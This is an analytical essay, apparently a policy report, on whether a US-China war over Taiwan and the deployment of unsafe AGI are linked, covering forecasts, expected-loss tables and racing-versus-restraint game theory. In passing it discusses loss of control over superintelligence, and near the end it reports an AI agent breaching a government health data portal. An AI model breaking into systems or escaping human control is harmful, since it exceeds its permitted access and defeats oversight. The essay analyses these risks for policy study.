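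War and unsafe AGI are only weakly correlated because each depends mostly on things other than the policy. Similarly, fast driving might double a driver's chance of a fine and of a crash, but most fast drivers have neither in a given year, so a fine is a poor predictor of a crash. The weak correlation is therefore not evidence that the policy has little effect.

The correlation also doesn't show whether racing raises or lowers both risks. If racing halved both risks instead of doubling them, the correlation would be the same. If racing doubled one risk and halved the other, as in the usual trade-off, the correlation would be about −0.025. If the observer were certain that the United States would race, the correlation would be zero, although racing would be just as dangerous.

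Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that a common cause of this kind could operate even without AGI, because merely believing in an AI arms race could weaken precautions and make fighting more likely. They map possible causes but don't estimate their size. They also leave out most of the ways AI could reduce such risks, so their argument doesn't establish the net effect.

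### A shared unknown

War and loss of control could also be linked because both depend on whether superintelligence would arrive quickly and give its first owner a decisive advantage, which is unknown. Katzke and Futerman argue that both are more likely if it would. They take this premise from the case for racing without trying to prove it. They also accept that case's other assumptions, including that governments are rational and understand what superintelligence could do, and ask what else follows.

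They say superintelligence would be decisive only if it improved its owner's military power suddenly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement or step in to stop it. A rival that understood this would see the project as a threat to its survival, and might gamble that a limited attack could stop the project without starting an all-out war.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this danger. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race. The project might stay secret, but its electricity use, supply chains and staff would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to win and so have no need to attack, but then the race would be so close that neither side could slow down for safety without falling behind.

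Better security would not remove the problem. If Chinese spies could steal the American research, China could keep up, and the United States would gain little from racing. If they couldn't, China would have a stronger reason to attack. Strict security might also require concentrating the project's work in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy.

The same assumptions bear on the risk of losing control of AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is overall, but argue that a sudden jump in capability makes it more likely. Methods that controlled one system might fail on a far more capable one, and researchers would have little time to find new methods. A superintelligence that could defeat the world's armies would also have to act with considerable independence, and losing control of it would be about as bad as an accident could be. Katzke and Futerman also warn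 that whoever controlled such a system could overpower the winning country's democratic institutions.

When war and unsafe AGI depend on the same unknown, multiplying their overall probabilities can underestimate the chance of both. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence would be fast and decisive. If it would be, war has a 35% chance and unsafe AGI a 50% chance. If not, the chances are 5% and 10%. Suppose also that the two events are independent in each case. Overall, war then has a 20% chance and unsafe AGI a 30% chance, and the chance of both is 0.5 × (0.35 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.10) = 9%. Multiplying the two overall chances would give 6%, which underestimates the chance of both by a third.

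The link is probably weaker than this, because loss of control depends on what superintelligence is actually like, while a decision to attack depends on what leaders believe about it. In the example, if leaders' beliefs were unrelated to the truth, the chance of war would be 20% in both cases and the chance of both disasters would fall to 6%. Katzke and Futerman avoid this problem by assuming that governments are well informed. This assumption is fair in a reply to people who argue for racing on the same assumption, but we can't rely on it when estimating probabilities.

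Faster AI progress might also make war less likely but unsafe AGI more likely. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country could gain a decisive advantage gradually, but think this less likely because its rivals would see it coming and act first. If they are right about the rivals, a slow, visible advance could be more likely to cause a war than a sudden jump, which might be over before anyone could respond. The slow advance would also give researchers more time to make AI safe. And if nuclear deterrence survives superintelligence, as Fearon expects, a rapidly developed and poorly controlled AI could still be dangerous without giving a rival the same reason to attack.

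Decisive superintelligence is only one possible common factor. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines paths by which smaller wars might contribute to war between great powers, catastrophic terrorism and loss of control over AI. It finds five factors that several of these paths share: the quality of information, how little time leaders have to decide, how threatened great powers feel, how widely AI capabilities spread, and the erosion of norms. A regional war that made Washington and Beijing more afraid of each other could raise both the risk of war over Taiwan and the pressure to deploy AI quickly, even if neither government had changed its AI policy.

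### Direct causation

One disaster can also cause the other. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use the philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without necessarily being one itself. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, for example by killing everyone. War between great powers is the usual example of a risk factor, because it could lead governments to build or use more dangerous weapons.

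In the first row of the earlier table, unsafe AGI has a probability of 0.30 and the joint probability is 0.08, so the probability of war given unsafe AGI is about 27%, compared with 20% overall. We can't infer what causes what from these figures, because the same joint probability could arise if war leads governments to deploy unsafe AGI, if an AI that nobody controls starts a war, or if both disasters share a cause.

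The difference matters to anyone trying to prevent war or unsafe AGI. Suppose diplomats ruled out a war over Taiwan while the race continued. The chance of unsafe AGI would fall from 30% to 27.5% if the link in that row is entirely causal and runs from war to AI, but it would stay at 30% if the link comes from a shared unknown. The diplomats could not work out from a joint forecast alone which result to expect.

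All three kinds of dependence can operate together. A race might make war more likely, leaders' fear of a decisive AGI might raise the risk further, and the war might then push a government to deploy an untested system. But a war that destroyed the chip supply could partly cancel the positive dependence that came from the race.

### When dependence changes the expected loss

It is natural to think that a positive correlation must make the overall situation worse, but this depends on how the damage combines. If the losses from the two disasters simply add up, the expected loss is:

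Expected loss = P(W) × loss from war + P(U) × loss from unsafe AGI

The joint probability doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose a war causes a loss of 10 units and unsafe AGI a loss of 100, with probabilities of 20% and 30%. The expected loss is 2 + 30 = 32, however often the two coincide. If those probabilities stay fixed, a stronger positive correlation makes it more likely that both disasters happen and more likely that neither does, and the two effects cancel out.

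The balance disappears if war and unsafe AGI together do more or less harm than the sum of their separate harms. A war could destroy the communications and trust that two governments would need to contain a dangerous AI, making a failure they might have survived in peacetime much worse. But if unsafe AGI killed everyone, an earlier war could add little to the total harm.

Throughout the table, the probability of war is 20% and the probability of unsafe AGI is 30%. Only the probability that both happen changes. In the fourth column, the loss from both together is 160 units, 50 more than the sum of their separate losses. In the last column, no outcome has a loss of more than 100 units.

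| Both disasters | At least one | Loss if damage adds | Loss if both are worse than the sum | Loss if total damage is capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48% | 32 | 33 | 31.8 |
| 6% (independent) | 44% | 32 | 35 | 31.4 |
| 9% | 41% | 32 | 36.5 | 31.1 |

Positive dependence raises the expected loss in one case and slightly lowers it in the other. The differences are small because the two disasters are fairly unlikely to happen together. They would be larger if society could recover from either disaster alone but not from both, since the expected loss would then depend almost entirely on the joint probability.

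A policy that raises both risks can still increase the expected loss when they are barely correlated. In the earlier example, the correlation was close to zero, but racing doubled the separate probabilities of war and unsafe AGI, so the expected loss with additive damage would double from 16 to 32. This calculation leaves out the possible benefits of racing, such as preventing a rival's AGI, so it can't settle the choice between the two policies.

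### Forecasts of a conflict over Taiwan

People have forecast a conflict over Taiwan more often than almost any other possible war, but they have asked different questions. *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) collected estimates from 886 people on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. In November 2025 they gave a 10% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2028. On a separate Metaculus question, which only 90 people had answered, the forecast chance of a full blockade was 40% by 2030 and 70% by 2035.

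The RAND Forecasting Initiative, in its *Forecasted Questions*, asked whether Chinese forces would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island in the six months from 1 December 2025. The consensus probability was 1%.

Polymarket lets people bet real money on events, and its prices serve as rough probabilities. In May 2026 its prices implied a 7% chance that China would invade Taiwan that year, according to dnoticias.pt's *Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (2026). In June the implied chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 was 15.5%, according to TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026). The 22% that Sosis quotes in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* came from another market, Manifold, which also implied a 37% chance of an invasion before 2030.

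To compare some of these, we can convert them to a yearly chance by assuming that the risk is constant over each period.

| Event | Date of forecast | End of period | Probability | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion, blockade or attack (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | December 2025 | June 2026 | 1% | 2% |
| Invasion (casens) | November 2025 | Start of 2028 | 10% | 5% |
| Invasion (dnoticias.pt) | May 2026 | End of 2026 | 7% | 11% |
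| Invasion (TradingPedia) | June 2026 | End of 2027 | 15.5% | 10% |
| Blockade (casens) | November 2025 | Start of 2030 | 40% | 12% |

The RAND question covered the widest range of attacks but produced the lowest yearly figure. This may be partly because an invasion needs months of visible preparation, so forecasters who see none can confidently rule one out for the next half-year but not for the next three years.

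Polymarket's figures may also be too high. A trader who thought the true chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 was 5% could bet against it at 84.5 cents on the dollar, for an expected profit of about 12% over a year and a half. This is a modest reward for tying up money and taking the risk, so traders may not push the price down. All these forecasts also predate the October report in The Straits Times that American officials think an invasion before 2028 is unlikely.

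Estimating the chance of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan requires a forecast of whether the United States would respond if China invaded, as well as a forecast of the invasion itself. Metaculus' *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond* (2022) asked about the US response, and in October 2024 the combined answer of 1,260 forecasters was 65%.

Multiplying this 65% by the 10% chance of an invasion by 2028 gives 6.5%. This is the right kind of calculation, because the 65% is conditional on an invasion. But it assumes that an American president would be as likely to respond in 2027 as at any time before 2035. The 65% also dates from before Trump returned to office and began to use arms for Taiwan as a bargaining chip.

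### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

Estimates of the risk from AI vary even more, partly because people define catastrophe differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts thought that 18 of these risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030 if governments and companies took no additional safety measures. They expected competition between developers or states to be among the most harmful risks.

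The bar for a catastrophe was fairly low. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war over Taiwan would cost about a hundred times that sum in its first year. A catastrophe by this definition could also happen without AGI.

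The 18 risks also show why dependence matters with more than two events. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%, if they were independent, and 10% if they always happened together. The categories overlap, since an AI that helped someone build a biological weapon could count under more than one, so the true figure on these experts' views must lie between the two. The study describes its figures as a summary of expert belief, not as frequencies checked against events.

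In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group 0.12%. The chance of both a war over Taiwan and such a catastrophe by 2100 can't be higher than the chance of the catastrophe alone, so it is at most 0.12% on the sceptics' figure and 20% on the concerned group's, however strongly the two risks are correlated. The disagreement about AI therefore affects this estimate far more than any plausible disagreement about the strength of the correlation.

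Surveys about AI may also miss disasters that AI causes indirectly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that people who estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe probably did not count a great-power war that grew out of competition over AI. If such a war did not involve an invasion of Taiwan, it could be missing from both the AI estimates and the Taiwan estimates.

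### Questions that link AI and war

For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 118 AI researchers and 396 registered American voters about 18 risks in October 2023. They asked how likely it was that an AI arms race between the United States and China would lead to direct military conflict between their armed forces "in the next decade or two". Across all 18 risks, voters gave higher estimates than researchers.

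Voters who thought geopolitical risks were likely also tended to think catastrophic AI risks were likely. This correlation was weaker among the researchers surveyed, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that experts see the two kinds of risk as more independent.

People's estimates of two risks can be correlated even if nobody thinks the risks themselves are linked, so this correlation is weaker evidence of dependence than it looks. Suppose one person gives every risk a 60% chance and another gives every risk 10%. Their answers are perfectly correlated, even if both think the risks are independent. To find out whether someone thinks war and unsafe AI are linked, we would have to ask how their estimate of one would change if they knew the other had happened.

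The survey's respondents had published at leading machine learning conferences, which doesn't qualify them to predict wars. Only about 1.5% of the 8,000 researchers the survey team emailed took part. Their answers are best read as a guide to opinion in late 2023.

One forecaster at Samotsvety (2024), a group known for its record in forecasting competitions, came closer to a joint estimate. The forecaster gave about a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years. They put the chance of a very large war, one killing about a million people in a year, at about 60% with superintelligence and 25% without it. These figures imply a 24% chance of both and a 39% chance of a very large war overall. If the two events were independent, the chance of both would be about 16%.

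This is clear positive dependence, but it is one person's rough guess. It also covers any very large war and any superintelligence, safe or not. The forecaster noted that a takeover by misaligned AI might be hard to classify. If it counted as a war, part of the apparent link would come from counting the same event twice. Other forecasters in the group put the chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan at 15% to 20%, and one of them thought such a conflict had about a 40% chance of being that deadly.

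Traders in a tiny play-money market bet on the opposite question, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* In December 2025 they put the chance that a war would bring AGI closer at 18%, with all bets void if there was no war. This fits the view that a chip shortage would slow AI more than military spending would speed it up. But even after a war, nobody could observe when AGI would have arrived in peacetime, so it is hard to say how the market could be resolved. The question also doesn't cover whether the AGI would be safe.

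### Why the published figures can't be multiplied

None of these forecasts gives the chance that a war over Taiwan and unsafe AI will both happen, and no widely known forecast seems to. Multiplying two published figures, such as Polymarket's 15.5% for an invasion and the concerned group's 20% for an AI catastrophe, gives 3.1%, but that would be the chance of both only if the two risks were independent.

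The product of the two figures would not be the probability of any particular outcome. The first figure is for an invasion by the end of 2027, whether or not the United States fights, and comes from traders in 2026. The second is for an existential catastrophe by 2100 and comes from an earlier panel with a very different membership. Deploying unsafe AGI might also not lead to an existential catastrophe, since people might shut the system down in time. Finally, multiplying the figures assumes the two risks are independent, which is the assumption a joint forecast would be meant to test.

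Multiplying forecasts averaged across forecasters can also understate the chance of both disasters. Suppose half the forecasters give war and unsafe AGI a 40% chance each, half give them 10% each, and all of them think the two are independent. The first half would then give both disasters happening a 16% chance and the second half 1%, for an average of 8.5%. Multiplying the two average forecasts of 25% gives only about 6%.

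The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that comes closer to what is needed. Experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public estimated the chance that a catastrophe from any source would kill more than a tenth of humanity, and the chance that one directly caused by AI would do so. For many questions, respondents had to consider specific scenarios for AI progress, which is a way to examine an unknown that the risks share.

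To apply this method to Taiwan, the same forecasters would have to estimate the chances of four outcomes by the same date, adding up to 100%: war only, unsafe AGI only, both, and neither. They would do this once assuming the United States races and once assuming it holds back, to show how much they think policy matters. Repeating the estimates under fast and slow AI progress would show how much of the remaining link between war and unsafe AGI comes from uncertainty about the technology.

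## Choosing between racing and restraint when one policy moves both risks

If racing makes both war and unsafe AGI more likely, a government can't reduce one risk by accepting more of the other. The main remaining argument for racing is that it makes a rival less likely to reach AGI first and use it to dominate other countries. The choice then depends on how likely and how harmful the three outcomes would be, and on whether the rival would hold back too.

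### Expected losses under each policy

The losses and probabilities in the table are invented. The chances of war and unsafe AGI come from the earlier example in which racing raises both.

| Danger | Loss | Chance under racing | Chance under restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Unsafe AGI | 10 | 0.30 | 0.155 |
| Domination by a rival | 5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Expected loss | | 3.7 | 2.9 |

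The total loss from war, unsafe AGI and domination is 0.2 + 3 + 0.5 = 3.7 under racing and 0.1 + 1.55 + 1.25 = 2.9 under restraint. Racing makes domination less likely, which reduces the loss by 0.75, but it adds 0.1 through war and 1.45 through unsafe AGI. Restraint is better here, although it makes domination two and a half times as likely as racing does.

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead gives time for safety work. If that cuts the chance of unsafe AGI under racing to 0.10, the expected loss from racing falls to 1.7 and racing becomes the better policy. The two policies have equal expected losses when that chance is 0.22. Racing could therefore make AGI slightly less safe and still be worthwhile, but not if it nearly doubled the risk, as it does in the table.

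The effect on war matters much less. Even if an American lead ruled out war, racing would still lead to a loss of 3.25, because the chance of unsafe AGI in peacetime was 27.5% in the same example.

The loss from domination matters more. If a government thought domination was as bad as unsafe AGI, the loss would be 4.2 from racing and 4.15 from restraint, almost a tie. Katzke and Futerman give an example of such a government. It believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if it doesn't. If it cares only about its own survival, it builds the superintelligence.

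People who care about humanity as a whole might choose differently, because humanity could recover from Chinese domination but not from extinction. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. He thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

The table also leaves out the risk of domination by the winner's own leaders. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AGI project would have to preserve democratic control as well as technical control, for example by building a system that refused illegal orders, as a soldier should. A project that worked quickly and in secret would have little time for this. If racing added a 10% chance of a dictatorship at home, also with a loss of 5, the expected loss from racing would rise by 0.5.

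### If only one country holds back

The chance of domination under restraint depends on what China does. If both countries held back, neither would gain much on the other, and the chance might stay at 0.10. The expected harm from restraint would then be 2.15. If the United States held back alone, a Chinese company might reach AGI first and build it no more safely than an American one would. If this raised the chance of domination to 0.35 and the chance of unsafe AGI to 0.20, the expected harm from restraint would be 3.85, slightly more than from racing. Someone can therefore consistently favour mutual restraint and oppose unilateral restraint.

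Chinese companies would probably keep developing AI even without a state programme, and a year-long American pause could put them ahead. However, an American slowdown might slow them too, because they would have less to copy if they rely on American advances. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

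Unilateral restraint would probably do little at first to weaken deterrence over Taiwan, because training new models more slowly would not remove any American submarines or missiles from the region. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the general technological advantage that Washington already seeks, and suggest separate agreements for military drones and cyberweapons. The United States could therefore limit work on AGI while still improving the weapons most useful in a war over Taiwan.

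Unilateral American restraint would become more dangerous over time if the most capable models became essential for defending networks or planning operations, because a country that stopped improving them would become weaker. Chinese leaders might also take restraint as a sign that Washington was less willing to fight. But they would have less reason to fear a decisive American lead, and that fear is one possible motive for attacking. The net effect on the risk of war is unclear, so the chance of losing the lead is a better argument against unilateral restraint than the risk to Taiwan.

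Some unilateral measures avoid this problem. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States share methods for making AI do what its developers intend, since no state gains if its rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing these methods could make Chinese AGI less dangerous to everyone even if China kept racing. But a method that makes a model more obedient can also make it more useful to an army, so the United States would need to choose carefully which methods to share.

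### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

An agreement to hold back is hard to keep in a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whatever its rival does. In a trust dilemma, each country prefers to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races. The main obstacle is therefore a lack of confidence that the rival will hold back, rather than a temptation to cheat.

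*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how the same race can become either game. In this model for RAND, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and a faster pace with fewer precautions. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a benefit A, while the other receives a benefit B from adopting the technology later.

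In this model, each country has a 50% chance of getting AGI first if both choose the same pace. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either speeds up, both bear a cost c. This cost covers loss of control, misuse of AI and conflict between great powers, so war and unsafe AGI both count against speeding up.

By speeding up alone, a country gains a prize of:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

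Suppose A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3. Racing alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, so the prize is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The table shows one country's payoffs when the shared cost is 1 and when it is 3. It also shows the payoffs Katzke and Futerman use to illustrate a trust dilemma. The rival faces the same choices.

| Game | Country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
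| RAND model, shared cost 1 | Hold back | 7 | 4.8 |
| | Race | 7.2 | 6 |
| RAND model, shared cost 3 | Hold back | 7 | 2.8 |
| | Race | 5.2 | 4 |
| Katzke and Futerman | Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| | Race | 2 | 1 |

With a shared cost of 1, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 6, although they would get 7 if both held back. With a shared cost of 3, a country prefers to hold back if its rival does, because it gets 7 by holding back and 5.2 by racing. Once the shared cost exceeds the prize, the race becomes a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

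A country should then hold back if the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than the prize divided by the shared cost. In the second game, this threshold is 1.2 ÷ 3, or 40%. If the shared cost were 6, it would be 20%. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, it is only 11%.

Restraint requires less trust as a race becomes more dangerous. Suppose war accounts for 1 unit of the harm a race does to both sides, and loss of control accounts for 2. A government that worried only about war would think it was in a prisoner's dilemma, so it would race. If it considered both dangers, it would see that it was in a trust dilemma and that an agreement might work.

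Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments have the same information and agree about the danger. But if Washington put the shared cost at 3 and Beijing put it at 1, Beijing would race whatever Washington did, and Washington would then do better by racing too. Washington could also be the less worried government. Persuading the less worried government that the danger is real may therefore do more for an agreement than reassuring the one that is already worried.

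The RAND model also makes unilateral restraint look worse than it may be. In the model, one racing country creates all of the shared danger, so a second can join the race without adding to it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racers might be more dangerous than one. If a second racer increased the loss from that danger from 3 to 5, a country whose rival was racing would get a payoff of 2 by joining and 2.8 by holding back, so restraint would be the better choice.

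### When the countries can change course

Real countries can revise their plans as AGI gets closer. In another version of their model, Abraham and colleagues divide the race into rounds. AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Until then, each country earns smaller benefits from existing AI. If each country has to choose one pace for the whole game, mutual restraint is stable when:

(chance AGI arrives in a round ÷ chance it doesn't) × (prize − shared cost) < benefit per round of holding back − benefit per round of racing alone

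With a prize of 1.2 and a shared cost of 1, the left side is about 0.02 if the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, and 0.2 if it is 50%. As AGI gets closer, holding back must therefore bring greater benefits in the meantime. But with a shared cost of 3, the left side is −0.2 at 10% and −1.8 at 50%. Restraint could then survive even if racing gave a country up to 0.2 more per round in the first case, or 1.8 more in the second.

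Abraham and colleagues list a low chance of AGI in each round among the conditions that make cooperation easier. Their formula supports this only when the prize is greater than the shared danger. When the danger is greater, a higher chance of AGI in each round makes restraint easier to sustain, because a country that raced would probably face the danger soon.

Two countries could also agree to hold back until one of them cheats, after which both would race from then on. The threat of a permanent race works best if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both countries are better off both holding back than both racing. The second condition might not hold for AI companies, since better models bring in more customers. The threat also fails if a country can't tell that its rival is cheating.

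Root is more pessimistic about repetition. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries sabotage each other. Repeated rounds, powerful new weapons and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes each make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he finally adds accumulating dangers, so the two RAND papers agree that shared danger can make countries cooperate.

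### What verification would have to show

In a trust dilemma, inspections don't have to be perfect to work. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that China is holding back, and will hold back itself only if the chance is at least 40%. Inspectors would find a secret project 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they found nothing, the chance that China was holding back would rise to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20), or 68%, and Washington would hold back. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, even perfect inspections would fail, because each country would still want to race after learning that the other was not racing.

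To verify a limit on training, inspectors would need to know roughly how many advanced chips each country had, where they were and whether anyone was using them to train a system above the limit. They would also need to look for hidden sites. Speed would matter as much as accuracy, because an annual inspection might come too late if a country could turn a secret project into a decisive lead in six months.

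Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access inspectors need to confirm compliance could also let them learn military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that agreements are easiest when inspectors can tell military and civilian uses apart and the technology is not spread throughout the economy and armed forces.

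Ordinary AI fails both tests, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass. It would need huge data centres that satellites could see and that countries could keep separate from the computers running military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring features in the chips could provide further evidence.

The projects seem harder to tell apart than this implies. A satellite can show how large a data centre is, but not what its chips are calculating. Companies can use the same chips to serve customers and to train new models, and AI agents already do some of the companies' research. A project to build superintelligence could therefore look much like normal business. Inspectors would probably need access to company records or trustworthy monitoring features in the chips, both of which would be more intrusive than satellite images.

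A limit on training would also become less effective as algorithms improved. Epoch researchers estimated that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. Katzke and Futerman accept that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would make control harder, and Rendall and colleagues expect that developers could eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A verified limit could give safety researchers several more years, but whoever set it would have to keep lowering it.

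If it worked, such a limit would reduce both dangers by giving researchers more time and rivals less to fear. Enforcing it could bring back some of the risk of war. Katzke and Futerman think mutual fear of conflict might be enough to make states comply, without a threat to bomb the data centres of a state that cheats. But a suspected violation could cause a crisis, particularly if the evidence was unclear. If the agreement collapsed after several years, both countries might restart the race with far more chips than before.

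### Chips and the defence of Taiwan

Selling chips to China can lower the risk of war over Taiwan while raising the risk of unsafe AI. The sales give China more to lose from a war that closes Taiwan's fabs, but they also help Chinese developers catch up, which leaves American developers less room to slow down. Export controls have the opposite effects. They affect Chinese computing power more directly than they affect a decision about war, so they probably do more to preserve an American lead than to endanger Taiwan. But if American developers don't use that lead to slow down, controls add to the risk of war without making AGI safer.

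Selling older chips while restricting the newest would be a compromise. China would keep some stake in Taiwan's fabs, and its developers would stay behind their American rivals. But this would reassure Beijing only if Washington kept its policy stable.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told AFP that discussing chip exports at separate meetings could improve the atmosphere of talks about AI, TAG24 reports. Separating the two makes sense for talks about accidents but would not work for a limit on training, because negotiators would have to discuss how many chips each country could have and use.

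Stronger defences for Taiwan could lower the risk of war without speeding up AGI. Anti-ship missiles, mines and larger fuel stocks would make a quick Chinese victory less likely. They could also make up for any loss of deterrence if the United States held back on AI. But weapons take years to arrive, so Beijing might be tempted to act before then. It might also see large arms sales as support for Taiwanese independence.

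The benefit for AI safety would be small. In the earlier example, ruling out war cut the chance of unsafe AGI from 30% to 27.5% at best, so stronger defences that halved the chance of war would cut it only to 28.75%. Defending Taiwan is worthwhile for other reasons, but it can't replace measures that make AGI safer in peacetime.

### Resilience and AGI Rideout

Several RAND researchers want the United States to rely on resilience. In their AGI Rideout strategy, Frelinger and Mueller borrow from the measures that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disable and would develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that an adversary would expect to gain little from an attack.

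Michael Mazarr goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Under the strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would also improve its intelligence about Chinese AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect society against AI accidents and attacks. Data centres would be more spread out and better defended, and the armed forces would keep the ability to retaliate.

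Mazarr argues that nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, while the sabotage strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues depends on being ready to strike first. He expects superintelligence to develop gradually and unevenly, with no moment when one country can suddenly overpower another. If he is wrong, a promise not to attack would be least believable when it mattered most, because a country about to lose its deterrent would have a strong reason to break it.

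Both strategies should make war less likely, but they do less about unsafe AGI. If each country keeps investing to stay level with the other, neither has to slow down. Resilience could help indirectly, because a government that feels safe in second place has less reason to rush. Mazarr's strategy also includes research on controlling AI, but he doesn't say how a country would make time for it while keeping up.

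Spreading out and hiding data centres would protect AI projects from attack, but it would also make it easier to cheat on an agreement to limit training, because inspectors can monitor a few huge sites more easily than hundreds of small or concealed ones. Countries could reduce this problem by declaring all their sites to inspectors and defending them against attack, but this would give a rival a list of targets.

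Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience could also help a country compete. He expects accidents to be a normal part of using AI, because companies are adding unpredictable agents to already complex, closely connected systems. He cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that use AI, in which only one in five said they had mature rules for managing autonomous agents. The benefits of reaching AGI first would come over time, and accidents could offset much of the gain.

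Suppose one country deploys AGI two years before another. Each gains 10 units a year from it, but the leader loses 5 a year to accidents and the more careful follower loses only 2. The follower would overtake the leader a little over five years after the leader started. After ten years, the leader would have a net gain of 50 units and the follower 64.

If governments believed this, coming second would look less frightening. In the RAND game with a shared cost of 3, reducing the difference between winning and losing from 6 to 3 would mean that a country needed to see only a 20% chance of its rival holding back, instead of 40%, to hold back itself. But Jackson is mainly concerned with accidents that fall short of a global catastrophe. Resilience would be much less useful against an AGI that people could no longer stop, and a follower couldn't overtake a leader that already had a decisive advantage.

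### The US–China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed AI's risks, and China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry, according to 24 Chasa's *Радио Китай* (2024), which relays a Chinese state broadcaster. Little cooperation followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue. At the time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Both governments could pursue that aim without slowing their own companies.

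At their September summit in Washington, the presidents agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share.

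Neither government can tell the other about an AI incident it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both countries would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then need to agree on when to notify each other, and probably employ technical staff to do so. He thinks one likely reason for a notification would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

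Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both presidents. A high threshold would keep minor incidents from overwhelming the channel, but might exclude early warnings that would help engineers stop an agent before it did serious damage.

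A crisis channel is one of the few measures that could lower both risks while giving up little. It could prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and help both sides contain an AI system that was spreading. But it would not reduce the pressure to develop AGI quickly. A government might also hesitate to use it, because reporting an accident could reveal a weakness or sound like an excuse. A channel helps only if officials use it when relations are bad, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

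The governments scheduled their next exchange for November 2026. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported Bessent as saying that the work had begun. He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them. The article reports no proposal from him to limit training. Shared testing methods could make AGI safer, but neither government would learn from them whether the other was holding back.

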